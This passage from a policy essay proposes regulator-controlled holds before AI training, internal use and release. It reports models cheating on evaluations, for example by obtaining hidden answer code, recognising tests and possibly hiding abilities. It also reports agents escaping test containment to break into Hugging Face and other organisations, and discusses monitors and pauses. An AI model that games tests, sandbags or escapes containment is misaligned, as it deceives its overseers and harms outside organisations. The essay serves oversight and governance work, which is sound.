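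Another objection is that a small, polite group of users will produce a clean record whatever the model is like. This is largely true of malicious use, and no minimum period fixes it. Step 2 can still reveal accidents, broken monitors and wrong forecasts, which are the faults a company can repair most cheaply before millions of people depend on the model. The regulator should not treat the Step 2 record as evidence about malicious use, and should rely on the paid attackers in Step 1 for that.

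Some critics fear the regulator more than the models, and even Anderljung and colleagues, who support licensing, warned that narrow political interests could abuse the power to hold back AI. Anthropic's experience illustrates this concern. When the government ordered the suspension in June, the company was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Trump had said that "left-wing nut jobs" ran it, as The Irish Times reported. The best reply is that the government issued the June order without licensing power, under a law written for exports and with no published criteria. Licensing with written results, deadlines and a right to appeal would leave officials less room for abuse. A hostile agency could still write unreasonable criteria, so Congress or a court would need the power to review those too.

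Finally, a hold adds no protection if an equally capable model is already available to the public. Anderljung and colleagues would count an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what people could do without it. A regulator could apply the same test during the steps, ending a hold early if the developer shows that a public model does as well on the dangerous tasks. The comparison would have to test the public model as people can actually use it, including its filters, because a model that refuses those tasks does not justify ending the hold.

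## Raising the capability of AI models in steps under a regulator

Limits on the use of one model don't apply to the next, which can cause harm before any customer has access to it. To control capability steps, a regulator would have to act before a developer trains a model, before the developer's staff use it and before the public gets it, as in the design below. As with the usage steps, the numbers are illustrative and no agency has tried the design.

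### Holds before training, internal use and release

The regulator sets capability levels in advance, each about four times the last. One possible measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The levels might be 10, 40 and 160 hours, with separate limits for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

Computing power, which a developer can estimate in advance, determines when it has to file, and measured ability determines whether it may continue.

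| Hold | What the developer may not do yet | What it must show | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Start a run with more than twice the computing power of its last accepted model | A forecast of the model's abilities; tested containment and monitoring; protection of the weights | Regulator, within 30 days |
| Checkpoints | Train past each further doubling | Abilities within the forecast | Developer, after giving the regulator 96 hours |
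| Internal use | Let staff connect the finished model to company systems | Ability tests, and safeguards that match the level reached | Regulator |
| Release | Admit outside users | Safeguards that hold up against outside attackers | Regulator; the usage steps then begin |

The tests for the last two holds would take about three months in total. Internal use gets its own hold because it gives the model access to much more than a test does. At OpenAI, employees can let a model reach the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

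Further training can also push an accepted model past its approved capability level. In their sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues limited further training to about 10 percent of the computing power used in the original run, and the same figure would serve here as the point at which a hold applies again.

### What developers have promised

Developers once promised something similar. In the December 2023 first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would test for dangerous abilities at least every time a model's effective computing power doubled. Effective computing power counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the interval at a fourfold increase. The three early policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* all set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short.

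However, each company designed its own tests, judged the results and could rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behavior.

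Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run (IT之家, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). By November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which models act as agents (Raj, *Stopped in 35 secs*, 2026). It also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved to customers (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

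This is the closest any developer has come to the design above, with holds at almost the same points. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI or sits on a committee of its foundation's board. A regulator could use the same documents and add a veto held by someone whose employer doesn't lose money when a run stops.

On 30 November Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for limits on capability. Altman wants developers to agree on thresholds and to show adequate safeguards before they pass each one. Amodei wants a law under which an agency sets the thresholds and can block training, internal use or release (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). He would rather limit ability than computing power, but he gave no figures for the thresholds. OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to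 a company that broke it (Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*).

### Measuring the level

A reactor crew reads the power level continuously from neutron detectors, and engineers check the reading against the heat leaving the core. Reducing the remaining measurement error allows a power increase of less than 2 percent, the smallest type of uprate.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. In one task it obtained hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the result in two other ways. The table applies each result to a hold at 40 hours.

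| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | If the estimate must be below 40 hours | If the whole interval must be below 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Continue | On the line |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Stop | Stop |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Stop | Stop |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress, so the scoring rule affects the estimate more than several generations of model improvements do. The burden of proof matters too. If the regulator could stop a developer only when the whole interval was above 40 hours, the developer could continue under either of the first two results.

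METR considered none of the three numbers robust. In May it had said that its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so a 40-hour hold would rely on a measurement that its makers don't trust in that range. METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also placed the model below the company's High threshold for self-improvement.

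That judgment seems reasonable, but experts made it after seeing the results, whereas a reactor's acceptance criteria are set before the test. A regulator could decide in advance that if cheating affects more than a set share of the long tasks, the test is void and the hold stays until testers have fixed the test. The developer would then be held back by a fault that may be partly the testers', since METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how much a model cheats, but a faulty test shouldn't count as a pass.

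#### Perplexity as an alternative

Eight days before Altman's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one token at a time. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ.

The value, which is lower when prediction is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, these values correspond to geometric-mean probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 percent.

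Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and a model can't change it by cheating in a test environment. Pachocki also suggested lifting the first limit only after developers reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to the systems that now read a model's written reasoning. That decision would then depend on the state of safety research as well as on tests of the new model.

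This measure has two serious faults as a way for a regulator to track capability. First, OpenAI measured these figures on its own internal code, and other developers use other data. Microsoft's AI chief has said that scores from different labs aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Second, the whole range from the first ChatGPT to models that can produce new mathematics is about ten percentage points, so a change of test data could easily hide a step in capability.

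Perplexity also does not reflect what developers add after the first stage of training. thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time developers taught models to reason step by step, which made them much more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would never have come into force. Perplexity could still replace computing power as the trigger for filing, because unlike computing power it reflects improvements in training methods.

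#### Models that recognize tests

To pass a startup test, a reactor's owner has to show that the plant can do something, such as cool its core without pumps. An AI developer passes a capability hold by showing that a model can't do something, so a weak test, a lazy tester or a model that underperforms on purpose makes a pass more likely.

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which undermines tests of behavior more than tests of ability. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, and Anthropic's November models seemed to do the same. Pachocki expects models to recognize both tests and training more often as they improve. A model could also hide an ability, though METR had the opposite problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried too hard to score well.

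METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behavior was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behavior. If the next model misbehaved less, METR could not be sure whether it was safer or had learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary tests before release don't provide.

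OpenAI's September guidelines would have developers track how often models recognize tests and stop if the rate exceeds a set limit. A regulator could adopt that limit. It would also need records of how the model behaved in ordinary research work, where the model had less reason to suspect a test. Finally, the regulator would need the right to publish its findings. METR didn't have that right in June, when OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information, although METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions.

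### Forecasting the next model

A regulator deciding whether to allow a training run needs a forecast of the model's abilities, because those abilities don't exist yet. Reactor engineers also need a forecast before each startup test.

Broad measures such as time horizons and perplexity have followed trends long enough for a developer to predict roughly how its next model should score, but researchers can't predict which abilities will come with that score. Pachocki named the range in which he expects the next transformative abilities and then wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before one model began to solve many of them.

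The 2025 method of Jones and colleagues doesn't help here because it needs a model that already exists. Belfield bases his plan for regulating training on the assumption that more computing power will keep improving performance, and he says the case for the plan would be much weaker if that stopped being true.

The broad trends may not hold either. Pachocki thinks AI systems could start a rapid series of improvements in early-stage training as soon as 2027. If that happened, a forecast based on past models would be wrong when a regulator most needed it.

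Even so, a rough forecast is useful if the regulator treats a miss in either direction as a reason to stop. Suppose a developer's last accepted model had a time horizon of 12 hours, and the next is due eight months later. With a doubling every four months, the forecast is 48 hours, and the regulator might accept anything from 24 to 96. The developer would have to prepare the safeguards for the 40-hour level before training began. A result of 200 hours would mean that capability had grown much faster than expected. A result of 11 hours would suggest that the testers had failed to draw out the model's abilities, and the developer would have to explain it, so a weak test would no longer help the developer. The regulator should calculate the trend from every company's models, since a single developer could choose a forecast that suited it.

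### Harm during the tests

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the sealed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

Those break-ins resulted from testing, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented them. Reactor crews can find faults at 5 percent power, when an accident could release little radioactive material. Tests of dangerous AI abilities have to bring out the ability at full strength, so the only protection is the containment around the model. The training hold therefore comes first, and the developer has to attack its own containment before it trains a stronger model inside. OpenAI now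 tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet.

#### The pauses that followed

OpenAI's pauses in August followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 20 September another model in training got past a network block and reached the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company stopped work on its most capable models and resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает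 ИИ-модель*.

| Company and month (2026) | What stopped | For how long | Who allowed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet | Varied; many were still paused on 18 August | OpenAI, job by job |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
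| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests; its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic, in January at the earliest |

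OpenAI's restart in August partly resembled power ascension. While the largest run was on hold, the company did smaller runs and tests to check the models' behavior and the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It accepted delays, and its monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. The holds were real, but in every row the company that wanted to continue also decided when it could.

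Outsiders can't easily check such a pause either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training begin. The best evidence for the delay is that Anthropic's October filing to sell shares, where a false statement carries legal risk, had mentioned a delay of more than a month. A regulator could check a pause directly. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

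A regulator should not try to make the emergency decision to stop. OpenAI says it can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of deciding to, and that all model requests fail if the control system breaks down. No outside agency could act that fast. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. That result is encouraging, but it overstates how well the monitors work, because the engineers knew about the incident when they built them. The September alert is better evidence because it came during a live run.

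The developer should be able to stop a run at any time, but the regulator should approve the restart after a serious incident, as the NRC did at Seabrook. The review would have to be fast, as with a return to wider use, or a developer might hesitate to report a small escape.

### Three months out of eight

If the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, a fourfold step takes eight months. A three-month test program would take up more than a third of that time. How much it delays the next model depends on whether the developer can prepare that model while the tests run.

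| Size of step | Time to grow that much | Time from one level to the next if work on the next model stops during tests | Resulting time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Fourfold | 8 months | 11 months | 5.5 months |
| Eightfold | 12 months | 15 months | 5 months |

If all work on the next model stopped during the tests, fourfold steps would raise the doubling time for task length from 4 months to 5.5. Over two years, task length would grow about 21 times instead of 64. If the developer could instead plan its next model during the tests, it might lose almost no time.

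Using the new model for research before testing is finished would defeat the purpose of the tests, since a dangerous system would already be at work inside the company. Under Amodei's plan, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The 60 to 90 days fit within a three-month test program, so the two could run at the same time while staff continued their research with the older model.

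On these figures, fourfold steps look workable. Twofold steps don't, because testing would then take up three months out of every four. Eightfold steps are easier on the developer but let more untested ability build up between holds. The schedule would stop working if progress sped up. With a doubling every two months, for example, a fourfold step would take only four months, and testing would take up three of them.

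The number of decisions seems manageable. If five developers each crossed a level every eight months, there would be about 7.5 crossings a year and, with three main holds at each, about 22 decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. Most releases would not cross a level. At Anthropic's 2026 pace of a new top model every 72 days, two or three would come out between one capability hold and the next.

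### Competition and evasion

#### Rival companies

A developer that pauses alone may lose its lead. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos, Tech Trenches reports. This risk may explain why the voluntary pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks.

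A rule that binds every developer removes most of this problem, since each would stop at the same level. But a company that reached 40 hours first would spend three months in tests while a rival two months behind caught up, so it would have a reason to stay just under the line or understate its scores. Forecasts that flag unexpectedly low scores would help, as would evaluators inside the company. The rule would still shorten the front-runner's lead, and a company that spends billions to be first will fight it for that reason.

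#### Rival countries

Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes his essay. If every fourfold step delayed American companies by the full three months and Chinese companies never slowed, a 6-month lead would last two steps (22 months) and a 12-month lead would last four (44 months).

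Those are pessimistic assumptions, because developers can overlap much of the testing with other work, and Chinese companies rely partly on methods that others discover first. Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports and on China's use of foreign data centers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if America slowed. On balance, the objection is a reason to keep the holds short and start talking with Beijing early, but a poor reason to have no holds.

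The political obstacles look worse than the numerical ones. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's first essay in September, Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins." China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development. If each government sees a test program as a maneuver by the other, they will have trouble agreeing on a shared level or on who may inspect a data center.

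#### Paper compliance

A developer could also write a safety case that satisfies the regulator but run its business by other rules. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own policy, and doubts that a required risk report would be hard for a reluctant company to game. The regulator could ask for the document the company uses to approve its own training jobs, as OpenAI now has, and on-site evaluators could check whether staff follow it. According to thezvi, developers have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could require that access and punish evaluators who leak what they see.
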